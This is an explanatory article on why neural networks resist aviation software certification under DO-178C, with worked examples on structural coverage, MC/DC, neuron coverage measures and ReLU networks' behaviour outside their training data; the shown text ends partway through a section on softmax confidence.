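# Why the behaviour of neural networks on novel inputs is hard to certify

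## What must be shown before safety-critical software may be used?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure could kill people, destroy property or damage the environment. Aircraft, medical devices and nuclear power stations use it. To certify such a system, a public authority examines the evidence for it and decides whether it may enter service. For civil aircraft, the main authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

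A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Networks can do things that conventional programs do badly or not at all, such as finding a runway in a camera image. Aircraft makers would like to use them, but they are difficult to certify. A developer of safety-critical software has to show that the software meets its requirements and has no unintended behaviour, meaning any output or function that is outside the requirements and could affect safety. Engineers have usually ruled out unintended behaviour by examining the code. But a neural network's code reveals very little about what the network will do, and an unwanted response may appear only when the network receives an input that nobody tested.

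### Severity and rigour

Certification of airborne software begins with safety engineers listing the ways each of the aircraft's functions could fail and classifying each failure by its worst effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, limits how often each class of failure may occur. The class also determines the development assurance level (DAL), a letter that sets how rigorously the developers must work.

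| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Average probability allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10,000,000 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
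| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or a little more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| E | No effect on safety | no limit |

These probabilities suit a pump better than a program. A pump's maker can measure how often pumps wear out, but software fails because of faults that are present from the start and take effect whenever an input triggers them. For this reason, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) warn in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the usual statistical methods of quality control for physical devices do not apply to software. Testing every possible input would reveal such faults, and may be practical for a simple system, but the FAA accepts that for a complex one it is either impossible or would take far too long.

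Regulators therefore accept development assurance in its place, meaning all the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. A level A label means that the developers did everything level A calls for, not that somebody measured the software and found that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

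### From requirements to code

The main guidance on development assurance for software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in December 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces the series back to 1982. A complete rewrite in 1992, DO-178B, introduced the five levels, and DO-178C is an update of that rewrite. The guidance consists of objectives, activities that would satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), following DO-178C is one acceptable way to comply with the regulations, but not the only one. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) contains the same provision and adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety. A developer may therefore,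 in principle, propose another kind of evidence for a neural network, but evidence of equal strength is difficult to find.

Under DO-178C, the software team receives requirements from the designers of the wider system and turns them into high-level requirements for the software. At all but the lower levels of rigour, the team refines these into low-level requirements and an architecture, detailed enough for a programmer to write source code from them. A compiler translates the source code into the executable code that runs on the aircraft. Testers write tests from the requirements rather than the code, and check each output against the requirement.

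During development, the team keeps a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. This is called traceability, and it lets the team find requirements that have not been implemented and code that does not trace to any requirement. Developers can then justify every line of embedded code (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*).

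This verification must show that the executable code satisfies the software requirements, and it must give "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". Darren Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, shortens this to showing that the software implements its requirements "and nothing else". Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, served on the committee that wrote DO-178C.

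DO-178C deals much more with requirements than with danger, for reasons it leaves implicit. Holloway explains them in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*. A separate safety analysis comes first and is meant to put everything that safety needs into the requirements. If it has done so, software that meets its requirements is safe. Holloway wrote in 2012 that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial accident to a software error. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 showed that this approach can fail when the specification is wrong. In each crash, the flight-control software responded to one faulty sensor by pushing the nose down, as its designers had specified.

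Testing against requirements supplies good evidence that the software does what it should, but much less evidence that it does nothing else. Question 43 in DO-248C, a companion volume to DO-178C that answers frequently asked questions, concerns this gap. According to the answer, which Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce from an earlier edition, the committee realised while drafting the 1992 guidance that code with no link to a requirement might never run during requirements-based tests, and could do something unintended in flight. The committee needed a further check that was technically feasible, and chose structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code those tests have exercised. If the tests show that every intended function works, and the analysis shows that the tests reached all the code, the two together give "a greater level of confidence" that nothing unintended remains.

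### A branch that nobody asked for

Suppose an aircraft's warning horn is required to sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, and to stay silent at all other times. A programmer writes five lines of code to meet these requirements.

```
1   horn = off
2   if height < 500 and gear_up:
3       horn = on
4   if height == 137:
5       horn = off
```

Lines 4 and 5 should not be there. Perhaps the programmer added them to silence a tiresome noise while working with a simulator that happened to be at 137 feet, and forgot to remove them.

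A tester who has only the requirements writes three tests. The horn should sound at 300 feet with the gear up, and be silent at 300 feet with the gear down and at 800 feet with the gear up. A careful tester also checks the boundary, at 499 and 500 feet. The program passes all these tests. Nothing in the requirements suggests trying 137 feet, and a tester who picked whole-number heights at random between 0 and 40,000 feet would pick it about once in 40,000 attempts.

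Structural coverage analysis does not depend on luck to find the problem. The analyst runs the same tests with a tool that logs which lines execute, finds that line 5 never ran, and someone then has to explain why. NASA's software handbook gives four possible explanations for a gap in coverage, each of which requires action. The code may do something essential that nobody wrote down, in which case the team adds the requirement and tests it. There may be a requirement but no test for it. The code may be deactivated, meaning that it was included on purpose but is not meant to run in this configuration, in which case the developer has to justify leaving it in. Or the code may be extraneous. Here the traceability record contains no requirement for lines 4 and 5, so the developer deletes them.

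The developer may not take the expected result from the code, by reading line 4, seeing that the code turns the horn off at 137 feet, and writing a test that expects "off". The test would pass and coverage would reach 100 per cent, but the fault would remain. The answer to another of the frequently asked questions rules this out because a test derived from the code can only confirm what the code already does. Coverage measures how thorough the requirements-based tests were and is not itself a kind of testing.

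Full coverage does not prove that software is free of faults either. Suppose the programmer had instead written a single line that set the horn's volume to 50 / (height − 137). Every test would execute that line, so the log would have no gap, but the program would still divide by zero at 137 feet. Reviews, tests with abnormal values and mathematical analysis of the code are used partly to catch such faults. Coverage works best when an unwanted function has its own piece of code, as it very often does in software that people write by hand.

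### Modified condition/decision coverage

The weakest form of structural coverage in DO-178C is statement coverage, in which every statement runs at least once. Level C software must achieve it, while developers of level D software need not measure structural coverage. Level B software must also achieve decision coverage, in which every decision in the program comes out both true and false. Level A software needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

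A condition is a single true-or-false check, and a decision is the whole expression built from such checks. Line 2 of the horn program is one decision with two conditions: the height is below 500 feet, and the gear is up. To achieve MC/DC, the tests must also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

| Test | Height below 500 feet? | Gear up? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
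| 300 feet, gear up | true | true | true |
| 300 feet, gear down | true | false | false |
| 800 feet, gear up | false | true | false |

The two tests at 300 feet differ only in the position of the gear, and the decision changes, so the gear condition independently affects the decision. The two tests with the gear up differ only in height, and again the decision changes. These three tests therefore achieve MC/DC for line 2. The pair at 300 feet would have been enough for decision coverage, since one gives true and the other false. However, a faulty program that ignored height, and so sounded the horn throughout the cruise, would have passed both.

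A decision with *n* independent conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that a survey of five level A airborne systems found two expressions with 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests. According to Holloway, the committee wanted developers of level A software to explore all of the logic but knew that this was impractical, so it adopted MC/DC as a compromise, borrowing an approach from hardware logic testing that three aircraft programmes had already tried.

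### What a neural network is

A neural network consists of many copies of one simple calculation. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its input numbers by a number called a weight, adds the results and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

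Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. For the inputs 3 and 1, the total is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and the neuron outputs 4. For the inputs 1 and 3, the total is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, and it outputs 0. Engineers say the neuron is on in the first case and off in the second. The activation pattern for an input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off.

Neurons stand in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network with a single ReLU layer between input and output computes

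f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases. Larger networks repeat the pattern. In a system that Cofer describes for steering an aircraft on the ground, the input is a camera image and the output is an estimate of where the centreline lies.

A neural network gets its weights from training rather than from a programmer. In supervised learning, the form that most proposals for safety-critical systems use, engineers collect examples and label each with the right answer. They choose the number of layers and a few settings for the training procedure, and give the weights starting values. An optimisation program then runs the network on the examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Engineers hope that the finished network will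 generalise, or give correct outputs for inputs that were not among the examples. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe sums up the difference from ordinary programming as "the data is the algorithm".

Engineers accept this arrangement because for some tasks they have no better way to say what they want. Goodloe, a computer scientist at NASA, asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird. Vidot and colleagues, two of whom work at Airbus, point out that no text or model can describe every way a runway may look through a given sensor, in every weather and light. Developers instead supply images, perhaps millions, and rely on them to complete the requirement.

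Neural networks are hard to certify even when their behaviour is deterministic. Training usually involves chance, since engineers tend to start from random weights and shuffle the examples. But Vidot and colleagues consider only networks whose training ends before they are installed. (A system that kept learning in flight would be even harder to certify.) The numbers that make up such a network are fixed, so the same input gives the same output every time, as in the horn program. Keeping it deterministic on real hardware, within limits of memory and time, is an ordinary engineering problem that Vidot and colleagues separate from the new ones. An engineer can work out by hand what the network will do with any particular input, but has no way to know what it will do with all the inputs that nobody has specified.

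### Cofer's argument

Cofer brought these points together in a 2022 talk to the High Confidence Software and Systems Conference. *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* argues in three steps, each of which undermines an assumption behind certification. Cofer presents the steps as possibilities. Unintended behaviour may arise in a network in ways that the established checks would not reveal, but Cofer does not estimate how often. Suppose, for example, that a developer replaces the five-line horn program with a small network and trains it on recorded flights, with height and gear position as inputs and "on" or "off" as the output.

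In present practice, engineers associate unintended behaviour with an identifiable feature of the software, such as particular lines of code or an element of a design model. If the horn network goes quiet at 137 feet, there is no equivalent of line 5 to find. Its source code is a short routine for multiplying and adding, which would be the same if the network recognised birds. Different training changes the weights and the behaviour but not the code, according to course material from NIST, the US standards institute. Cofer had already concluded in the 2020 presentation that nothing in such source code traces to design intent. Neural networks therefore violate the assumption that every function has its own place in the code, where traceability or a gap in coverage will expose it. Researchers have since devised coverage measures that count neurons instead of lines, though Goodloe considers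 the simplest of them easy to satisfy and not very meaningful.

Behaviour that no programmer put in can come from the data. If the crew had muted the horn on one of the recorded flights, a batch of examples from around 137 feet would be labelled "off" when they should be labelled "on", and training would fit the network to the mistake. The optimisation program would have worked correctly, and a reviewer who read every line of it would find no fault. Vidot and colleagues list mislabelled data, biased data and an inadequate learning process among the possible causes of unintended behaviour, and judge that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent it. Certification relies on the assumption that behaviour follows from requirements through decisions that people made, wrote down and can review, but part of a trained network's behaviour comes from the examples, including anything in them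 that nobody noticed. Vidot and colleagues concluded that the existing standards give too little guidance for a complete demonstration of conformity, and aviation bodies have begun work on rules specifically for machine learning.

Finally, a novel input, one that differs from every training example, may produce what Cofer calls "novel activations" in the network, and these may lead to an unexpected and possibly dangerous output. Pilots seldom fly at 100 feet with the gear up, so the recordings may contain no such case. The horn network will still produce an output there, but that output will depend on weights fitted to other heights. In the original program, once lines 4 and 5 are removed, the same lines run at 300 feet and 301 feet, so a passed test at one height is good evidence about the other. Certification depends on that inference whenever it accepts a finite set of tests, because the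 tested inputs must represent the untested ones. With a network, an engineer cannot tell from the code which untested inputs a given test represents.

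## Why does exercising every part of a neural network reveal so little?

Structural coverage exposed the stray lines in the horn program because the programmer had given the unwanted function lines of its own. A program that runs a neural network has hardly any separate parts. To compute one layer, it needs little more than this:

```
1   for each neuron in the layer:
2       total = the neuron's bias
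3       for each input to the layer:
4           total = total + weight * input
5       output = 0
6       if total > 0:
7           output = total
```

These seven lines compute every neuron in every layer. Line 6, which implements the ReLU, contains the only branch that depends on the data. An input that turns one neuron on and leaves another off exercises both sides of that branch, and almost any input to a network of realistic size will do this. Such an input runs every statement and makes every decision come out both true and false. Since the decision in line 6 has only one condition, the same input also achieves MC/DC, the measure for level A software. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer conclude in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the classical measures no longer distinguish a thorough set of tests from a poor one, because a single test case can reach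 100 per cent.

A stricter analyst might treat each neuron as having its own copy of line 6. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) considered this approach in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*. They found that if the neurons use a smooth function such as the arctangent in place of the ReLU, there is no "if" at all, and one test still achieves MC/DC. With the ReLU, the number of ways in which the branches can combine doubles with every added neuron, and they judge the task intractable. However, MC/DC requires only that each neuron be on in one test and off in another, not that every combination be tested. This is usually feasible but, as a very small example shows, does not achieve much.

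### Two networks that pass the same tests

Suppose a network must output the larger of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The training data consist of three correct examples: (0, 0) → 0, (1, 0) → 1 and (0, 1) → 1. Two possible results of training are

Network A: ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

Network B: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂)

Each network has two neurons and adds their outputs. A neuron counts as on if its output is above zero.

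| Input | Wanted output | A's neurons | A's output | B's neurons | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | off, off | 0 | off, off | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | on, off | 1 | on, off | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | off, on | 1 | off, on | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | on, on | **2** | off, on | 1 |

Both networks give the right outputs on the three training inputs, with the same activation patterns. Each neuron is on for at least one input and off for at least one, so coverage is complete for both networks. A training program that measures only the error on these examples has no basis for choosing between them.

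At (1, 1), well within the stated range, A outputs 2 instead of 1. Both of its neurons are on together, which no training input had caused. Whenever both inputs are above zero, A outputs their sum, so its error equals the smaller of the two. A is right only where one of the inputs is zero, and all the training data lie there. B is right for every permitted input because its first neuron adds exactly the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂.

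An unfamiliar activation pattern does not necessarily lead to a wrong output, however. At (1, 0.5), both of B's neurons are on, which never happened in training either, and B correctly outputs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

No single weight in A is wrong. A and B run the same code and differ only in the weight that connects x₂ to the first neuron, which is 0 in A and −1 in B. Changing that weight to −1 would fix A, but so would leaving it alone and changing the weight that connects x₁ to the second neuron from 0 to −1. The result, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), also computes the larger number. Making both changes gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is the distance between the two inputs. That network also fits all the training data, but it outputs 0 at (1, 1). The weights in A are wrong only in combination, and only in relation to the requirement. If the task had been to add the two numbers, the same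 three examples would have been correct, and so would A.

With only two inputs, any competent tester would try (1, 1). But they would have to get the idea from the requirement, because the coverage results for A contain no gap like the one at line 5 of the horn program. For a camera image with a million pixels, nobody can list the combinations worth trying.

Cheng and colleagues saw larger networks diverge in a similar way. They studied networks that suggest a car's next movement on a motorway from 84 inputs, such as the positions of nearby vehicles. After checking that the training data contained no examples of the dangerous manoeuvre, they trained networks of several sizes on the same data. They then calculated the highest leftward speed each network could suggest when another vehicle was on the car's left. These maximum speeds ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second, and not every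 network satisfied the safety property.

### What a reviewer can trace

Traceability fails for a related reason. The number 500 is in the horn program because a requirement mentions 500 feet. Network A has a weight of 1 between x₁ and its first neuron because that value, together with all the others, reduced the error on three examples. Nobody chose that weight, and no document explains it. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) extends the earlier point about source code to layers, neurons and weights, and calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to trained models.

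Developers can also keep a record of how a network was produced. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), by Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at the aviation company Xwing, lists what determines the output of an image-processing network: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs on the aircraft, and the image itself. If training is deterministic, a developer who stores everything on that list except the image can rebuild the network exactly. Such a record is valuable after an incident, when investigators want to know which data produced a faulty version. But it explains only where the weights as a whole came from, not what any individual weight is for. The record for network A would show no errors, because its three examples were correctly labelled and its training program worked as designed.

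Some engineers have tried to restate the aim of certification so that it depends less on lines of code. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes the Overarching Properties, a framework that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. One of its three properties, innocuity, requires that any part of the implementation not needed for the intended behaviour have no unacceptable impact. Lines 4 and 5 of the horn program violate this. But the intended behaviour of network A requires every part of the network, including the parts that produce the unwanted output, since removing either neuron would make the network fail on its training data.

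Aviation researchers are now studying how to detect unintended behaviour as a separate problem. Henry Späth and Zamira Daw presented *Towards Detecting Unintended Behaviors in Machine Learning Algorithms* at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference in September 2024. Two months later, Luettig, Daw and colleagues still listed how to mitigate unintended behaviour as an open research question.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

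If the code is the wrong thing to measure, one could measure the network instead. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage for this purpose, on the analogy that tests which leave neurons inactive miss part of what the network has learned, just as tests of a program can miss a branch. Its definition is simple:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* in at least one test) / (all neurons)

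No requirement sets the threshold *t*, so the tester chooses it, and the result depends heavily on that choice. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues scaled each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 and measured the coverage that unaltered images achieved on eight networks. Average coverage was 86 per cent with a threshold of 0, 23 per cent with 0.2, 5 per cent with 0.5 and 1 per cent with 0.75.

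Full coverage is easy to reach at low thresholds. For network A, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and adds that faulty behaviour in corner cases can remain even at 100 per cent coverage.

Later measures set stricter requirements for each neuron. Multisection coverage divides the range of outputs that a neuron produced during training into equal sections, and requires a test in every section. Boundary coverage looks for outputs beyond that range. Top-*k* coverage requires each neuron to be among the most active in its layer for some test. All of these would miss network A's fault, because they examine neurons one at a time and the fault appears only when two are on together. A tester could take each neuron through its whole range with inputs such as (0.1,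 0), (0.2, 0) and so on, then (0, 0.1), (0, 0.2) and so on. A would pass every test because one input is always zero, and each neuron would be the most active one in half of the tests. The input (1, 1) would not count towards boundary coverage, because each neuron had already produced an output of 1 during training.

Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, tried in 2019 to capture the relations between neurons with four measures modelled on MC/DC. In the one closest to the original, sign-sign coverage, each neuron is a decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. Two tests cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if three things happen between one test and the other:

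- the neuron in the earlier layer switches on or off;
- no other neuron in the earlier layer switches;
- the neuron in the later layer switches.

The other three measures replace one or both of the switches with a large change in value. As with MC/DC, testers need not try every combination. One of the networks that Sun and colleagues tested has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons. It has 2,860 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers, but up to 2¹⁵² activation patterns, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵.

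Even so, the three training inputs give network A full sign-sign coverage. Between (0, 0) and (1, 0), the first neuron switches on, the second stays off, and the output rises above zero. Between (0, 0) and (0, 1), the second neuron switches on, the first stays off, and the output again rises above zero. (Sun and colleagues count a total of exactly zero as on, so applying their rule strictly would require shifting the biases slightly.) Requiring the tests to produce every activation pattern would catch the fault in A, which has only four patterns. Sun and colleagues discuss a measure of this kind but call it computationally intractable for networks of practical size.

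### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

A measure that misses some faults could still be useful if test sets with higher coverage usually found more of them. Sun and colleagues offered some evidence that they do. They generated tests to satisfy their measures and counted how many were adversarial examples, which are inputs that a person can hardly tell apart from one the network handles correctly, but that change the network's answer. On a network that classifies small colour photographs, the tests reached over 90 per cent sign-sign coverage, and 84 per cent of them were adversarial.

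*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers another explanation for such results. According to the paper, adversarial examples are almost everywhere in the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, while natural examples are sparse. A program that searches close to known inputs for wrong answers will therefore find many, so the errors attributed to coverage were probably found because of the search.

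Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the relationship on a larger scale. They took two standard programs for generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards even activity across a layer, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the weight on this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each, for networks that read digits, classify photographs or steer a car. They then calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, for each combination of eight networks, two attack programs and four thresholds. Of the 64 correlations, only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more) and 33 were negative. Both strong correlations came from the same digit-reading network under the same attack, and the corresponding correlations under the other attack were slightly negative. Raising coverage also tended to make the images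 less realistic.

The method partly explains the negative results. The attack programs had to optimise for both wrong answers and evenly spread activity, and as the weight on even activity rose from zero to its maximum, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65 to 35 per cent. Adding any second goal would probably cause some of that fall. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only a lack of correlation. They warn against making coverage the target of test generation, but do not call it useless.

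*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared sign-sign coverage, the MC/DC analogue, with the share of adversarial inputs in 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each for one photograph-classifying network. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage. The experiment used only one network and one attack because sign-sign coverage takes a lot of computation, but its result agreed with the study's results for five simpler measures.

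Newer measures have more basic problems. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed neural coverage, which measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that this number can fall when a tester adds tests. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 in two tests, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still included. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by ignoring any test that fails to raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4 per cent below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

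Kim and colleagues also question the assumption behind much of this research that a better test set must have higher coverage. A set made up entirely of strange cases may find many faults but leave most ordinary behaviour untested. Likewise, in a conventional program, one test that triggers a crash covers less code than a full set of tests that all pass. A coverage measure may therefore capture how broadly someone has tested even if it correlates weakly or negatively with fault-finding.

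The studies also define faults narrowly. Kim and colleagues observe that research on coverage has concentrated on adversarial examples, and that no comprehensive collection of real neural network faults exists yet. They instead used 101 mutants, which are networks with deliberately planted mistakes of the kind developers make. The ordinary test set detected 44 of them. A version of the test set with small adversarial alterations that did not change the original network's answers detected 46. The difference is tiny, but Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such an altered set must be weaker. Nobody has yet shown that any coverage measure reliably leads testers to faults like the one in network A, which affects ordinary inputs rather than altered ones.

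A better measure might improve on these results, but it would still count only what the network contains. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high neuron coverage may mean only that the test set shares the biases of the training set. For example, a runway-finding network might be trained and tested only on images without snow. The tests may still activate every neuron, since training without snow shaped what each neuron responds to. The coverage figure would then give no indication that snow was missing.

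### The same weakness in ordinary software

Full coverage can miss faults in ordinary programs too, as it missed the division by zero at 137 feet. For example, a programmer who has to return the larger of two numbers might carelessly write `return x1 + x2`. This program would pass on all three examples from network A's training data, and those examples would execute all of its code.

MC/DC has the same weakness. Suppose an alarm must sound if at least one of two detectors senses smoke, but the programmer writes a condition that is true only when exactly one does. Three tests (neither detector, the left one alone, the right one alone) achieve MC/DC, and the faulty program passes them all. The alarm stays silent when both detectors sense smoke, the untested case that corresponds to (1, 1).

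No line of code corresponds to a missing requirement, and features that work separately can interact badly. Suppose a second requirement for the horn program lets the crew silence the horn with a button. They press it during one approach, climb away, and return with the gear still up. The horn stays silent because nobody required it to rearm. The tests for both requirements pass, every line has run, and every line traces to a requirement. There is also evidence that conventional coverage may be a poor guide to how many faults a set of tests will find, and Harel-Canada and colleagues compare their results to that evidence.

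Engineers have more ways to find such faults in ordinary code than in a large neural network, because the checks other than coverage depend on people being able to read what they are checking. A reviewer who sees `return x1 + x2` beside a requirement for the larger number will notice the mistake. A reviewer of the horn program can search for every line that changes the silencing switch and find that none turns it off. Anyone can read network A in the same way, because it has only two neurons. The photograph-classifying networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested have more than 500,000 neurons each, and unless interpretability researchers can find recognisable mechanisms among them, a reviewer has nothing comparable to read.

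Gaps in coverage are also less useful in a network. The gap at line 5 of the horn program led the team to question that code and then delete it. If no test activates a certain neuron, the neuron may be unnecessary, it may handle a rare but important case, or it may do harm in an untested situation. The developer can search for an input that activates it, but has no description of what the neuron was supposed to do.

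Neural networks are also harder to repair without side effects. An engineer can tell from reading the program that deleting lines 4 and 5 changes what the horn does only at 137 feet. Changing one weight to turn network A into network B alters the output for every input in which both numbers are above zero. In this case all those outputs were wrong, but in a larger network many of them would have been right, and the developer would have to test them again. The difficulty arises because one weight affects the outputs for many inputs, not simply because the behaviour is stored as numbers. A conventional program may look up its answers in a large table, but if each entry applies to a stated range of inputs, an engineer can check or correct one entry without changing the rest.

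These differences are partly a matter of degree, since no one can foresee every interaction in a program with millions of lines. But developers of ordinary software can use coverage and traceability to find and remove unwanted functions that have their own code, so reviewers can concentrate on missing requirements and interactions. In a neural network, almost every unwanted function comes from interactions among its parts, so developers can rarely find and remove it this way.

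## What does a network do with an input unlike its training data?

Almost every image from an aircraft's camera differs from every training image in at least a few pixels, so a network in service nearly always works on novel inputs. To judge which inputs might cause trouble, engineers compare them with the training data and with the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Cofer uses this comparison to distinguish three properties related to unintended behaviour. The examples in the table are for a network that finds runways and whose ODD is daylight approaches in visibility of at least five kilometres.

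| Property | Where the novel input lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Inside the ODD, between the training examples | A runway that no training image shows, on a clear morning |
| Stability | Very close to a training example | A training image with faint sensor noise added |
| Robustness | Near the edge of the ODD or beyond it | An approach in haze, with visibility of barely five kilometres |

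Researchers who study adversarial examples often say "robustness" when they mean stability in this sense.

Cofer also gives an example of the behaviour engineers look for. A collision-avoidance network from Boeing always turned the aircraft away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction, but did not turn it away when the other aircraft was approaching and the two were at the minimum distance.

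### One formula for each activation pattern

A ReLU neuron either passes on its total or outputs zero, so the network computes a single linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, for all inputs with the same activation pattern. V and a depend only on the weights, the biases and the pattern. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. Each region has flat sides, and the formulas of neighbouring regions agree where the regions meet, so the output never jumps.

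Suppose a network has to square a number, as a program might when it estimates braking distance from speed. The training data are 0 → 0, 1 → 1, 2 → 4 and 3 → 9. This network fits all four examples exactly:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(x − 1) + 2 · ReLU(x − 2)

| Input | Neurons on | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | first | x |
| 1 to 2 | first and second | 3x − 2 |
| Above 2 | all three | 5x − 6 |

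At 1.5 the network outputs 2.5 instead of 2.25. The error is small because the examples at 1 and 2 fix both ends of the line. Beyond 3 there is no example to fix the far end, and the network continues along the line 5x − 6. At 6 it outputs 24 instead of 36, and at 10 it outputs 44 instead of 100. The activation pattern at 6 and 10 is the same as at 3, which was in the training data, so a network can be badly wrong without producing a new activation pattern.

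More training data improves a network only within the range the data cover. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with twelve neurons to square numbers between −3 and 3. Going from 5 examples to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends the networks effectively used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra examples mostly moved the bends to better places. Training provides no information about where a bend should go outside the range of the data.

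### Past the last example

A ReLU network is linear within each of a finite number of regions, so its output must eventually follow a straight line in any direction. In practice this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, fitted straight lines to networks' outputs along directions leading away from the training data, and the lines always explained more than 99 per cent of the variation. Their proof that outputs become linear covers only an idealised network that has two layers, is infinitely wide and learns in infinitely small steps, but experiments with other depths and widths gave the same pattern.

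Xu and colleagues show that a network can learn a linear relation and extend it correctly to any distance, provided that the training examples cover every direction. When they held one input constant in training, or restricted some inputs to negative values, the errors outside the training data were much larger. They connect this to a problem with photographs, where a network that has seen camels only in deserts may extend what it has learned incorrectly to a camel on grass. Network A failed for a similar reason, since none of its training examples had both inputs above zero.

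The same reasoning applies to relations made of several straight pieces, provided the training data covers every bend. A ReLU network trained on both sides of zero can learn the absolute value, |x|, and extend it almost without error. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a sawtooth with fifty teeth. A large enough network could represent it exactly, but after training on only three of the teeth, it would still get the other forty-seven wrong.

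Replacing the ReLU changes how the network fails. In Rocha and colleagues' squaring experiments, the output of a network built from sigmoids, smooth functions that level off at both ends, also levelled off outside the training data. Its plateaus were near 20 and 23, although the largest value in training was 9. The output of a network built from GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU common in language models, kept growing in both directions but far too slowly. It was about 1,100 at 200 and 1,180 at −200, where the right answer is 40,000.

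### Growing confidence

A wrong number would do less harm if the network also signalled doubt. Networks that sort inputs into classes seem to offer such a signal. They compute a score f for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = e^(f_k) / (sum of e^(f_l) over all classes l)

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this confidence can grow towards certainty as the input moves away from anything in the training data. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it travels outwards along a ray. The ray crosses finitely many regions and cannot re-enter one that it has left, so it ends up in a single region for good. There the score of class l is α(v_l · x) + a_l, where v_l is the row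 of V for that class. If k is the class with the largest v · x, then

confidence in k = 1 / (1 + sum over l ≠ k of e^(α(v_l − v_k) · x + a_l − a_k)) → 1,

because every (v_l − v_k) · x is negative and α multiplies it. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical rows in that region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

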